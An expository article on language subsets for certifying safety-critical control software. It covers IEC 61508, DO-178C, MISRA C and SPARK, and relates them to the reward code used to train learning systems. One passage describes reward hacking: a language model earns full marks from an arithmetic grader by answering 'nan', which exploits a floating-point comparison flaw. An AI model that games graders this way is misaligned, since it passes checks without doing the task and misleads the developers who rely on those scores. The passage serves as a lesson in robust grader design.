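# Restricted language subsets for certifying safety-critical control software, and their use for reward code

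## What certification asks of control software, and what reward code is

Control software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. Such software moves the control surfaces of aircraft, sets railway signals and applies the brakes of cars. Before a program enters service, its developers have to convince a certifier that it meets its requirements on every flight or journey. In aviation, the certifier is a public authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Many developers write in a language subset, which is a programming language with certain constructs removed to make programs easier to understand and check. They then cite the restriction as part of their case to the certifier.

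Reward code, a newer kind of program, computes the number that a learning system is trained to increase. Programmers usually write it in ordinary Python, with no restrictions on the language. A mistake in reward code may not injure anyone directly, but the learning system tends to learn whatever behaviour the code scores highly, including behaviour that scores highly only because of the mistake.

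### The limits of testing

A routine that reads two 32-bit sensor values has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing a billion of them every second would take about 585 years. Most control software also stores earlier readings, for instance in a filter or a timer, so its real input is a sequence of values, and the number of possible sequences grows with the length of the flight. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) accepted in its basic guide to functional safety that testing all the behaviour of such systems is impossible in practice, though it still called testing essential. Developers therefore supplement their tests with reviews, documented requirements and analysis of the program text.

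No combination of these guarantees that software is free of faults. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards committee, concedes in the introduction to its current rail software standard, *Railway Applications* (2023), that nobody knows how to prove the absence of faults in safety-related software once it reaches moderate complexity, especially faults of specification and design. A developer can sometimes prove that code meets its written requirements, but this doesn't show that the requirements are right.

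### The standards and their levels

Of the four standards that recur in this field, IEC 61508 is the general one. It covers safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable equipment carries out in any industry, from emergency shutdown in a chemical plant to load indicators on cranes, and other committees base their own sectors' standards on it. Part 3 covers software, and its second edition dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The changes include clearer requirements on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking programs.

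ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles other than mopeds. Its Part 6 covers software, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines the terms used throughout the series. ISO confirmed the 2018 text of Part 6 in 2024 and now lists it as due for revision.

Most of the older literature on European rail software cites EN 50128. In November 2023, CENELEC replaced it with EN 50716, which also replaced EN 50657, the separate standard for software on board trains. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards.

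For avionics the document is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, which the US organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed together and issued in December 2011. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells Ada compilers and checking tools, describes it as the primary document by which authorities approve commercial airborne software. DO-178C sets objectives, and the developer proposes activities to meet them. Supplements adapt the objectives to particular techniques, such as formal methods. DO-178C is legally optional. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of showing compliance with the airworthiness regulations and allows others, but an applicant who chooses it must follow every part that applies.

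Each standard grades its demands by assurance level, the rigour it requires of the developers given how bad a failure would be.

| Standard | Field | Levels, from least to most demanding |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Any industry | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A, B, C, D |
| EN 50716 (earlier EN 50128) | Rail signalling and on-board software | Basic Integrity, then SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 |
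| DO-178C | Airborne software | E, D, C, B, A |

SIL stands for safety integrity level, and ASIL is its automotive version. The letters run in opposite directions, with Level A the strictest for aircraft and ASIL A the least strict for cars.

Software's level depends on the consequences of its failure, so engineers set it before anybody writes code. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes the two ends of the avionics scale. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, with multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft, and Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The same routine could be Level A in one installation and Level D in another.

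The IEC guide gives a smaller example, a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Workers lift the cover to clean the blade, and an interlock must stop the blade before it can touch them. The assessor considers how severe the injury would be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often workers lift the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. In the guide's example, the required level is SIL 2. If one piece of equipment performs several safety functions that are not sufficiently independent, IEC 61508 applies the highest of their levels to all of it, which gives designers a reason to keep critical code separate.

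A standard can have more levels than distinct sets of requirements. EN 50716 has five levels but only three sets of required techniques, because it requires the same techniques at SIL 1 as at SIL 2, and the same at SIL 3 as at SIL 4.

### From requirement to machine code

A chain of increasingly detailed documents links the hazard to the running program. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes the avionics version. System requirements state what the equipment as a whole must do. High-level software requirements state how the complete program must behave on its target computer, whatever its internal structure. Designers then choose that structure and write low-level requirements for each component. Programmers turn the low-level requirements into source code, which a compiler turns into machine code ("executable object code" in DO-178C).

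For example, the blade guard's system requirement is that when the cover rises 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and the brake stops the blade within one second. A developer might refine this into a high-level requirement that the software switch the motor off and the brake on within 20 milliseconds of the sensor reaching 5 mm, leaving the rest of the second for the blade to slow down. A low-level requirement might then be that one component compares the raw sensor count with 410, if that is the count for 5 mm. The source code implements this as a single comparison.

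An error can enter at any of these steps. Someone may convert millimetres to counts incorrectly, a programmer may write "greater than" where the requirement has "greater than or equal to", or a compiler may mistranslate a correct line. Developers look for such errors by reviewing each level against the one above it and by testing the machine code against the requirements with both normal and abnormal inputs.

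A language subset mainly makes it easier to establish what source code does, and therefore whether the code meets the low-level requirement. The quality of the requirement is assessed in the steps above, and whether the machine code does the same thing as the source is checked in the step below.

### Why general-purpose languages resist analysis

We can establish what a program does only if it has a definite meaning, and many programs in C, the most widely used language for embedded systems, do not. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) explains why. The C standard leaves some choices to each compiler, such as the sizes of the integer types. It leaves other choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, without requiring compilers to document them. The most troublesome gap is undefined behaviour,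 where the standard places no requirement on the result.

In their example, a programmer stores 1 in a 32-bit variable and shifts it left by 32 places. Shifting in 32 zeros should leave zero, but every Intel x86 processor from the 286 onwards uses only the lowest five bits of the shift count, to limit how long the instruction can take. In binary, 32 is 100000, and its lowest five bits are all zero, so the processor shifts by zero places and the variable still holds 1. The original 8086 did not truncate the count. Making all machines agree would have required extra instructions for every shift on some of them, so the C committee left the result undefined. A reviewer therefore cannot tell what the line computes without knowing the processor, and even that may not be enough, because a compiler may assume that undefined behaviour never occurs and rearrange the surrounding code accordingly.

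Bagnara and colleagues think that calls to "fix" C overlook the reason for its gaps, which are needed to keep compilers easy to write for almost any processor and to avoid hidden overhead in the code. C has no built-in checks for run-time errors for the same reason.

A second obstacle would remain even in a language with no gaps. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, as with returning a value between 0 and 1 for every input. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as containing no goto statement, which a tool can check by scanning the code.

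To prove this, suppose a checker could decide some property P, and suppose that a program that runs forever lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Take any program *q* that has P. To find out whether some other program *m* halts on an input *x*, write a new program that runs *m* on *x*, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like *q*. If *m* halts, the new program computes what *q* computes, so it has P. If *m* never halts, neither does the new program, so it lacks P. The checker's answer would therefore show whether *m* halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

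Rice's theorem concerns all the programs of a general-purpose language at once, so a tool may still settle the question for a particular program if it is allowed to answer "don't know" for others. An engineer must then spend time on each "don't know". Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to a real flight computer, because its memory is finite, but 64 kilobytes of memory can take 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ different states, which is too many to enumerate.

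### The trade that a subset makes

A language subset restricts what programmers can write so that people and tools can establish more about the resulting programs. Without recursion, and with a fixed bound on every loop, every routine is certain to finish, but programmers cannot write an open-ended search. Control software loses little from this restriction because a typical controller reads its sensors, computes its outputs and repeats at a fixed rate for as long as the machine is on.

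Bagnara, who sits on the MISRA C working group, and colleagues report that all the industrial safety standards now mandate or recommend language subsetting, including IEC 61508, ISO 26262, EN 50128 and DO-178C. MISRA C forbids or restricts error-prone constructs in C. SPARK removes the Ada features that proof tools cannot handle and adds contracts, which are machine-checkable statements of what each subprogram requires, what it guarantees and which data it touches. Lustre and its industrial relative SCADE are instead small languages designed for control, in which a program is a set of equations over values that change with time.

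### Reward code

Reward code trains a learning system, called the learner. The learner tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score for it, and changes to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose engineers want a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Fifty times a second their reward code might read the state of the simulator and compute

r = v − 0.001 · Σ τᵢ² − p

where v is the forward speed in metres per second, τᵢ is the torque at joint i, and p is 10 if the torso is less than 20 cm from the ground and 0 otherwise. The first term pays for progress. The second charges for effort, and the third for falling over.

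For a language model, the reward code is often a grader, a program that scores the model's text. A grader for arithmetic problems might take whatever follows "Answer:", convert it to a number with Python's built-in `float` function, and subtract the correct value. It returns 0 if the size of the difference exceeds 0.001, and 1 otherwise.

This grader gives full marks to a model that replies "nan" to every question. Python's `float` converts that text to the special value "not a number". Subtracting the correct answer gives "not a number" again, and Python treats the test of whether that value exceeds 0.001 as false, so the grader returns 1. Reward hacking is behaviour of this kind, which raises the output of the reward code without achieving what its programmers wanted. The model doesn't need to understand floating-point arithmetic to find the fault. It only needs to produce "nan" by chance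 during training, and the high score then reinforces that reply. A test suite made up of right and wrong numbers would not have revealed the fault.

The grader's author wants to know that, for every possible text, the result is 1 only if the text gives a number within 0.001 of the correct one. Similarly, the blade guard's certifier wants to know that the outputs meet the requirement for every sequence of sensor readings. Both are claims about all inputs, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide such claims for every program.

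The four standards give little direct help to someone writing a grader. They cover software installed in the aircraft, train, vehicle or plant, and the tools developers use to build it, whereas reward code shapes a learner's behaviour during training and may not be used afterwards. There is also little guidance on machine learning itself. A draft amendment to EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), will clarify the standard's provisions on machine learning but leave its technical requirements unchanged, because its drafters think standards for verifying such systems in safety-critical uses are still at an early stage.

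Python is in some ways easier to reason about than C. Shifting 1 left by 32 places in Python gives 4,294,967,296 on every machine, because Python's integers grow as needed. But the meaning of a line of Python depends on what the program has already done. The expression `speed * 2` yields 6 if `speed` holds the number 3, and "33" if it holds the text "3", which can easily happen when the value is read from a file. Programmers may annotate a variable with its intended type, but the interpreter does not enforce the annotation. Any module can also replace a function in another module while the program runs, so the definition a reader finds may not be the code that executes. An analysis tool for unrestricted Python must therefore determine which types and functions the program is using before it can check whether "nan" earns full marks.

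## MISRA C: banning constructs that invite error

MISRA C is a set of guidelines that restrict how programmers may use C. MISRA originally stood for Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, a British project that began in 1990 with government support. In 1994 the project advised developers of vehicle software to consider using a restricted subset of a standard language. According to Bagnara and colleagues, Ford and Land Rover were each drafting in-house rules for C at the time, and these efforts merged into the first edition of MISRA C, published in 1998. Aerospace, rail and medical developers later adopted it. *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (Bagnara, Barr and Hill, 2020) cites a survey of 1,703 firmware designers in which MISRA C was the most widely used coding standard apart from companies' own.

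### What C leaves open

The C standard leaves behaviour open in four ways. *MISRA – What's that all about?* (Banks, 2025), by the chair of the working group that writes MISRA C, gives the number of instances that the standard's annex lists for each.

| Kind of behaviour | What the standard requires | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation-defined | The compiler's makers choose and document the choice | Size of the integer types | 120 |
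| Locale-specific | The behaviour follows local conventions, which the makers document | Character set | 15 |
| Unspecified | The compiler picks one of several possibilities, and nobody has to document which | Order in which a call's arguments are evaluated | 61 |
| Undefined | Nothing | Shifting a 32-bit value by 32 places | 211 |

Knowing the compiler is enough to determine the meaning of a program that relies on the size of an integer, but it may not be enough if the program relies on unspecified behaviour. Suppose a program calls `difference(next_reading(), next_reading())`, and the next two sensor readings are 12 and 7. The result is 5 if the program evaluates the left argument first and −5 if it evaluates the right one first, and the compiler may choose a different order elsewhere in the same program. The C standard places no limits on the results of undefined behaviour, so a program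 that contains it may pass every test and then fail after a compiler update.

### What compilers gain

The gaps in C's definition let a compiler translate each operation into whatever the processor does fastest. An x86 processor uses only the lowest five bits of the shift count, so shifting 1 left by 32 gives 1, and shifting it by 33 gives 2. A 32-bit Arm processor uses the lowest eight bits, so a shift by 32 gives 0, and the result isn't 1 again until the count reaches 256. Because C leaves the results of these shifts undefined, compilers for both processors can use a single shift instruction.

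The result can vary even on one machine. If the compiler can determine that the count is 32, it may compute the result itself and store 0. If the program instead reads the count from a sensor, the processor does the shift and gives 1.

A C compiler can save memory in a program that contains both "String" and "OtherString" by storing only the longer one, because the shorter one is its last six letters. This is safe as long as the program never writes to either, so the C standard leaves such writes undefined. A program that attempts one may change both texts, or crash if they are in read-only memory.

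Signed integer overflow is undefined because older versions of the standard allowed three ways of storing negative numbers, which behave differently when a sum is too large. As Bagnara and colleagues point out, a compiler may therefore assume that overflow never happens. This makes some programs faster, but it can also remove a safety check. If a programmer writes `if (x + 1 < x)` to detect an overflow, the compiler may treat the condition as always false and delete the test and everything that depends on it.

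MISRA C has a general rule against undefined behaviour, Rule 1.3, and many specific ones. Rule 12.2, for instance, requires a shift count to lie between 0 and one less than the width in bits of the value being shifted, which excludes shifting a 32-bit value by 32.

Many other guidelines concern code that has a clear meaning but is easy to get wrong. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) sorts the 175 guidelines then in force by main purpose. Of these, 41 are meant to prevent misuse of the language, compiler or library, 38 to guard against programmers misreading or mistyping code, and 28 to warn against features that are useful but hard to use correctly.

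Rule 12.5, in the group on misreading, bans applying `sizeof` to an array parameter. If a function has a parameter written as `int32_t samples[10]`, C passes only the address of the array. On a 32-bit processor, `sizeof(samples)` therefore gives 4, although it looks as though it should give 40, the size in bytes of ten 32-bit integers. A routine that used the result to decide how much data to copy would copy one sample instead of ten.

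### Rules, directives and categories

Since 2012, MISRA has divided its guidelines into rules and directives. For a rule, the source code and the details of the compiler contain everything needed to judge compliance. One rule requires a default case in every `switch` statement, which is C's way of choosing between several branches. For a directive, a checker may also need the requirements, the design or some other document. Directive 4.14 requires programs to check the validity of values from external sources, and a tool can't tell which values are valid unless somebody has written that down. (The arithmetic grader that accepted "nan" lacked a check of this kind.)

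Rules also differ in how much code a checker must examine. Some can be checked within a single translation unit (one source file and the headers it includes). A missing default case, for example, is visible there. Other rules apply to the whole system. If two files each define a global variable called `gain`, each file may look fine separately, and only a tool that examines the complete program will find the conflict.

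Each guideline has one of three categories:

- mandatory, which developers must always follow;
- required, which they may break only with a formal deviation;
- advisory, which they should follow as far as is practical, and whose violations they should record.

*MISRA Compliance* (MISRA, 2020), which sets the conditions for claiming compliance, lets a project move any guideline to a stricter category but forbids it to downgrade a required or mandatory one. The project may "disapply" an advisory guideline, which means ignoring it altogether, if it documents the reason. The customer and the supplier agree on these changes at the start. They also need a plan that lists, for every guideline, the tool message or manual procedure that will detect violations.

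### When a tool cannot answer

Each MISRA rule is labelled decidable or undecidable. An algorithm can always determine whether code complies with a decidable rule, usually from names and types in the text. A rule is likely to be undecidable if compliance depends on the values variables hold at run time or on whether the program ever reaches a particular line. Of the 173 guidelines in force in 2018, Bagnara and colleagues counted 40 (36 rules and four directives) for which checking depended on such properties.

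Rule 17.2 forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions, because recursion makes it hard to bound how much memory the program will need. A tool can check for recursion by drawing a graph with a point for each function and an arrow for each call, then reporting a violation if the arrows form a loop, as when A calls B and B calls A. But C also allows a program to store a function's address in a variable and call the function through that variable, and the tool may be unable to determine where the arrow for such a call should go. A simple tool can flag every call of this kind as a possible violation, but this produces many false alarms. Programmers can make the check exact by avoiding these calls, though this limits them to a smaller subset of C than the rule requires.

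Rule 9.1, which is mandatory, forbids a program from reading a local variable before giving it a value. In MISRA's example, a function `g` creates a variable `x`, passes its address to another function `f`, and then returns the value of `x`. This is safe only if `f` sets `x`, but `f` may be in another file and may set `x` only under certain conditions.

The 2021 paper by Bagnara and colleagues gives an example of an error that testing would probably miss. A routine declares a pointer and sets it only if a device is idle, but then uses it either way. The device is usually idle, so the routine usually works. When the device is busy, the pointer holds whatever earlier code left in that part of memory. An attacker who can control those contents can make the program call a function of the attacker's choosing.

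A checking tool has to do something with the cases it cannot settle. Suppose it examines 1,000 places where a program reads a variable. It shows that 900 are safe and that 10 are violations, and it cannot decide the other 90. It can handle those 90 in several ways:

- It can stay silent about them. The developers then see 10 messages, all correct, but may miss violations among the 90.
- It can report all of them as violations. The developers then see 100 messages and miss nothing, but up to 90 of the messages are false.
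- It can mix these approaches by reporting some of the 90 and suppressing the rest, which risks both kinds of error.
- It can issue 90 separate warnings marked as uncertain. The developers miss nothing and know which messages need investigation.

Tools for finding bugs usually report nothing where they cannot decide whether code is faulty, because programmers soon stop using a tool that raises many false alarms. The Clang Static Analyzer, a free bug finder for C, largely takes this approach. Reporting nothing is a poor choice for MISRA compliance, because developers would need some other way to check the undecided places. When a tool reports such a place, MISRA asks developers either to change the code so that the message goes away or to record why the code complies. A qualified person must approve the record.

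### Why a cruder check may be better

More powerful analysis can reduce the number of undecided places, but Bagnara and colleagues argue that for Rule 9.1 this can defeat the purpose of MISRA C. The guidelines are meant to help people review code as well as to prevent undefined behaviour. Consider this fragment:

```c
int32_t gain;
if (mode == 1) { gain = 10; }
if (mode != 1) { gain = 20; }
output = gain * error;
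```

A sophisticated tool can determine that exactly one of the two conditions is true, so `gain` always has a value by the last line. A reviewer can see this here too, but in real code the two assignments might be a hundred lines apart, inside nested loops and branches. The code would still pass the tool's check, but a reviewer would have to redo the reasoning to confirm that the variable receives the right value. Bagnara and colleagues think the code isn't good enough if this takes more than 30 seconds or a minute per variable.

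They recommend a check like Java compilers' definite assignment check. It ignores the relation between the two conditions and tests only whether every path through the program text assigns a value. One path skips both assignments, so the check rejects the fragment, even though the program could never take that path. The programmer must rewrite the fragment with `if` and `else`, so that the tool can verify, and a reviewer can easily see, that `gain` has a value.

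The cruder check forces programmers to rewrite some correct code. They may also satisfy it by writing `int32_t gain = 0;` at the top, whether or not 0 makes sense. If someone later forgets to assign the real value, the code will pass the check and the controller will multiply its error by zero. Reviewers still have to ask whether the initial value is right, although they can find it quickly.

### Deviations

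Some embedded software cannot follow every guideline. Rule 11.4 discourages converting an integer into a pointer, because the result may not be a valid address. But a program often controls a motor or a sensor by writing to a fixed address. The hardware manual gives that address as a number, which the programmer has to convert into a pointer.

In such cases the developers write a deviation record. It identifies the guideline, describes the circumstances in which they may break it, gives the reason and the technical background, and lists any precautions. It must also let a reviewer find every place in the code where it applies. MISRA accepts four kinds of reason: better overall code quality, access to hardware, problems that arise only when a project combines its code with code from elsewhere, and the use of outside code not written to comply with MISRA C. It does not accept the developer's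 convenience as a reason, and it does not allow a deviation if a reasonable alternative would comply.

Many deviations are similar, so organisations can prepare permits for them in advance. A permit describes a situation in which a violation may be justified and sets the conditions for it. Developers still have to write a deviation record, but it can refer to the permit for most of its content. MISRA publishes some permits, but a project team must assess whether they suit its code.

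Bagnara and colleagues regard deviations as central to MISRA C. In their view, a guideline covers something dangerous that a programmer may do only if it is necessary and safe, and a colleague can quickly confirm both. They describe the process as a guided peer review.

The quality of that review depends on the people who do it. Banks complains that managers often use checking tools as a formality, while programmers just want to get their code past the checker and may never have read why a rule exists. MISRA warns that without a disciplined process, developers can easily abuse the freedom to deviate. A certifier assessing a compliance claim therefore needs to see the deviation records and the enforcement plan as well as the tool's final report.

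### From 1998 to MISRA C:2025

The number of guidelines has grown as MISRA has extended them to newer versions of C. This table uses Banks's counts and labels each version of C by the year ISO standardised it, so C90 is the 1990 version.

| Edition | Versions of C | Directives | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | C90 | – | 127 | 127 |
| 2004 | C90 | – | 142 | 142 |
| 2012 | C90, C99 | 16 | 143 | 159 |
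| 2023 | C90, C99, C11, C18 | 21 | 200 | 221 |
| 2025 | C90, C99, C11, C18 | 22 | 201 | 223 |

According to MISRA's own history, the working group split complex rules into single requirements in the 2004 edition and withdrew the option of checking compliance without a tool. The 2012 edition added the mandatory category and the labels for decidability. A 2016 amendment added 14 security guidelines, bringing the total to the 173 that Bagnara and colleagues counted.

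MISRA C:2025 is a small update. Banks says the working group released it because the next version of the C standard was late. Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, lists four new rules and two deletions, which account for the rise from 221 to 223 guidelines. One new rule forbids comparing a pointer with null implicitly, as in `if (p)`. Rule 11.4, on converting between integers and pointers, went from advisory to required, so a programmer who writes to a hardware address now needs a formal deviation. Other changes loosen the guidelines. For example, a branch of a `switch` statement may now end with `return` or `continue`, where programmers previously had to add an unreachable `break`.

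The working group also disapplied Rule 15.5, under which a function should have only one exit point. Rozenau traces this rule to assembly language, in which a program could jump anywhere. But in C, every `return` goes back to the caller. Some organisations still want the rule, so the working group kept it as an option. Qt, which sells a MISRA checker, warns that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 still encourage similar restrictions.

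The same edition came with new supporting documents. In one, MISRA (2025) maps the guidelines to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Another covers which guidelines would make sense for Rust, a newer language with stronger built-in protection against memory errors.

### Code written by language models

MISRA has long relaxed some guidelines for automatically generated code. MISRA (2025) defines automatic code generation as translating a model into source code. A model here is a diagram of a control system that engineers can also run as a simulation. Jill Britton of the tool vendor Perforce explained the relaxations to Flaherty in *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, saying that if nobody will read or edit the code, it doesn't matter whether a name contains a letter l that looks like the digit 1.

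Code from a language model does not fit this definition, because the starting point is usually a request in ordinary English and people read and edit the result. MISRA's introduction to code generation does not discuss AI, so the clearest account of its policy comes from Rozenau, whose employer, Parasoft, sells checking tools and has a member in the working group. Rozenau reports that MISRA holds AI-generated code to the same standard as code written by people, because language models lack the predictable behaviour of a conventional code generator.

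Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI-generated code needs this scrutiny. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for C++ code and checked it against MISRA C++:2008, a related set of guidelines for that language. All five broke the guidelines, with violations ranging from 13 for DeepSeek to 67 for Meta AI.

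Öztop (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, tested C instead. In December 2025, Öztop gave six AI assistants two tasks, three times each, and told them the code must comply fully with MISRA C. The easier task was to compute a checksum, a short number that helps a receiver detect errors in a message. The harder task was to encode a message so that it contained no zero bytes, which involves more work with pointers and memory limits. A commercial tool then checked the 36 programs against the 2012 edition of MISRA C.

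A raw count of violations is a poor measure of how dangerous code is. The 18 checksum programs contained 23 violations and the 18 encoders contained 132, but none broke a mandatory rule. Of the encoder violations, 68 were of the single-exit rule, which the 2025 edition had already disapplied. Without them, the encoders' average falls from 7.3 violations per program to 3.6. Only three violations concerned pointer arithmetic that could produce an invalid address, which is much more likely to cause a failure than an extra `return`.

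It is also a poor measure of whether the code works. Claude's three encoders had the fewest violations, averaging one per program, but only one passed the functional test. ChatGPT's three encoders averaged 5.3 violations, and all of them passed. ChatGPT had more violations partly because it also wrote a decoder that Öztop had not asked for, and the extra code gave it more chances to break rules. Three attempts per task are too few to rank the assistants reliably, and the models are now a year old.

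Better instructions may help. The preprint *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes a larger before-and-after experiment with condensed versions of the rules, covering four models and 26 C++ tasks with 20 runs per condition. It uses the newer MISRA C++:2023.

### Can compliance add faults?

Les Hatton, whose 1995 book *Safer C* was an early argument for restricting the language, became one of MISRA's main critics. He objected that too many violations of the 2004 edition had nothing to do with real faults. A programmer who faces thousands of messages may overlook the important ones. He also warned that "compliance may make matters worse not better", because changing code to remove a harmless violation can introduce a fault.

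Removing violations reduces the number of faults only if the share of violations that are real faults is greater than the chance that an edit introduces a new one. Suppose a program has 1,000 violations, 2% of them are real faults, and 3% of edits introduce a new fault. Removing all the violations would then eliminate about 20 faults and add about 30. The comparison isn't exact, because tests would catch some of the new faults and a rule might prevent particularly serious ones.

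Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, studied the chip maker NXP's software for a small card that let a phone or handheld computer receive television. The card's driver contained about 91,000 lines of C, and they analysed 214 versions from August 2006 to June 2007. The programmers had not used a coding standard, which suited the study because programmers who followed MISRA C would already have removed most of the violations.

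Boogerd and Moonen counted 141 rules in the 2004 edition, and a checking tool found violations of 72 of them. In one of two comparisons with the project's database of reported problems, they calculated violations and open problems per thousand lines for each version, to see whether the two rose and fell together. They used densities because large programs tend to have more of both. The number of violations jumped when the programmers added a single header file of 8,000 lines.

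They also followed individual violations from version to version. A violation counted as a correct warning if programmers changed or deleted the line while fixing a reported problem, and as a false alarm otherwise. This method is more precise, but it works only if the records show which changes fixed which problems.

The comparison over time gave different results in different phases of the project. In the first phase, the programmers mostly added features, and the number of open problems rose from 27 to almost 40. Violations of individual rules did not correlate significantly with faults. From February 2007, the programmers concentrated on fixing problems until none remained open. In this phase, violations of many rules correlated positively with faults, while a few rules correlated negatively, meaning that they had more violations when there were fewer faults.

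These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each daily build shares nearly all its code with the next, so the 214 versions amount to far fewer than 214 independent observations. The number of open problems fell to zero during the second phase, so anything else that declined over those months would correlate with it, whatever the cause. Testing 72 rules at the usual 5% threshold would also be expected to produce three or four significant results even if none of the rules had any connection with faults.

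### The follow-up study

Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, examined a larger and more mature NXP product, a component of a television platform, over about 40 releases. This time they compared violations with faults by release, file and individual line. The tool flagged 30% of all lines, and a single rule accounted for 83% of the violations, which supports Hatton's complaint about noise. Across releases, they found no overall relation between violation density and fault density.

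For individual lines, they added a test that takes account of luck. If 5% of a project's lines are faulty, a tool that picks lines at random will be right about 5% of the time. A rule is informative only if it does better than this. Let *p* be the share of faulty lines in the project, *n* the number of lines that the rule flags, and *r* the number of those that turn out to be faulty. The probability of doing at least this well by random choice is

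P(X ≥ r) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = r to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k lines from n. Suppose that *p* is 5% and a rule flags 100 lines, of which 10 are faulty. Random choice would find five on average, and it would find 10 or more about 3% of the time, so the rule probably carries some information. With seven faulty lines the probability would be 23%, which is easily explained by luck.

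Boogerd and Moonen concluded that 10 rules significantly predicted where faults were. They also proposed comparing each rule's success rate with the share of newly written lines that later proved faulty, which gives a rough estimate of *b* in the calculation above. A team that inherits old code could then start with the rules that do best in this comparison and skip the noisy ones.

The test treats every line as an independent draw, but a programmer who fixes one fault often changes several neighbouring lines, and a badly written passage may contain many violations. Ten correct warnings could therefore all come from one fault, and the calculation would then exaggerate the evidence. Neither study counts faults that nobody found during the project. This matters especially for the television component, where only 17% of the files changed, because every violation in an unchanged file counts as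 a false alarm even if the line is wrong. Boogerd and Moonen partly addressed this by also analysing the changed files separately.

### What a violation means

Bagnara and colleagues would not expect most violations to be faults. A programmer who converts a correct hardware address into a pointer breaks Rule 11.4, but the program works as intended. A reviewer who sees the violation knows to check the address. Similarly, a recursive function may run correctly for years, but MISRA C bans recursion because it is hard to show how much memory it needs. On this view, MISRA C serves to prevent errors and make code easier to review, so its value should not be measured by the share of violations that are faults.

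This is a reasonable reply to the finding that most violations are harmless, but it doesn't answer Hatton's point about edits. If a change carries a risk, its benefit has to outweigh that risk, whether the benefit is fewer faults or easier review. MISRA largely agrees about old code. Its compliance document warns that for code with a good track record, the risk of introducing a defect may outweigh the benefit of making it compliant. For new code, it tells developers to check compliance as they write, before review and testing. Following a rule then carries much less risk, because there is no working code to disturb.

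The studies therefore help in deciding whether to clean up existing code, but they provide little evidence about the effect of writing code under MISRA C from the start. Researchers would need to compare similar projects that did and did not use the guidelines to measure that effect. Boogerd and Moonen could not make that comparison because neither of their projects followed a coding standard.

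## SPARK Ada: a subset designed for proof

SPARK is a subset of Ada, which the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 1970s for embedded systems. SPARK's designers first decided what they wanted a tool to prove about programs, then removed the Ada features that hindered those proofs, whereas MISRA C bans error-prone constructs.

The project began in the mid-1980s at the University of Southampton, where a team had had some success verifying a subset of Pascal and wanted to do the same for safety-critical software. They wanted results that held for every compiler and target machine, so they eliminated undefined behaviour and any dependence on choices that Ada leaves unspecified. They banned some constructs and built a tool to check that programs use the others safely.

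### What each restriction makes possible

An ordinary SPARK function returns a value and has no side effects, so the order in which a compiler evaluates an expression does not affect the result. In C, `difference(next_reading(), next_reading())` could give 5 or −5, depending on which call runs first, because each call also advances to the next reading. SPARK rejects this expression. The programmer has to fetch the two readings in separate statements, whose order determines the result.

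SPARK also forbids harmful aliasing, in which two names refer to the same memory and the program changes it through one of them. Suppose a procedure receives a table as a parameter, sets the first entry of a global table called `Current` to zero, and then reads the first entry of its parameter. If a caller passes `Current`, the procedure reads zero when the compiler passes the table's address, and the old value when it passes a copy. Ada allows compilers to do either, so SPARK rejects the call. The ban also simplifies proofs, because an assignment to one variable cannot alter what the tool has established about the others.

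Ada programmers can define number types whose ranges fit the quantity being represented rather than the machine's integer size, such as a height from 0 to 500 millimetres. A tool cannot rule out overflow when a program adds two arbitrary 32-bit integers, but it can when the program adds two of these heights, because the sum is at most 1,000. Without such ranges, a tool would raise far more false alarms about overflow.

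SPARK had no pointers until 2019. It now allows them under an ownership rule like the one Rust made popular. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the program can reach the data only through that owner. After the assignment `B := A`, the program must use `B` to reach the data. A procedure may also borrow ownership and return it when it finishes. Programmers can build lists and trees this way, but not doubly linked lists, in which two pointers lead to the same element. Because of this restriction, the proof tool can treat a pointer as a value that may be missing, and proofs about it are no harder than proofs about other variables.

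Few developers write a whole system in SPARK. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* describes the system that issues certificates for MULTOS smart cards. About 30% of the software was in SPARK, including the core that enforced security, and the rest was in ordinary Ada, C++, C and SQL. A setting in the source code, `SPARK_Mode`, determines which parts the SPARK tool analyses. When SPARK code calls a procedure outside the subset, the tool assumes without proof that the procedure meets its contract.

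### One procedure, from contract to proof

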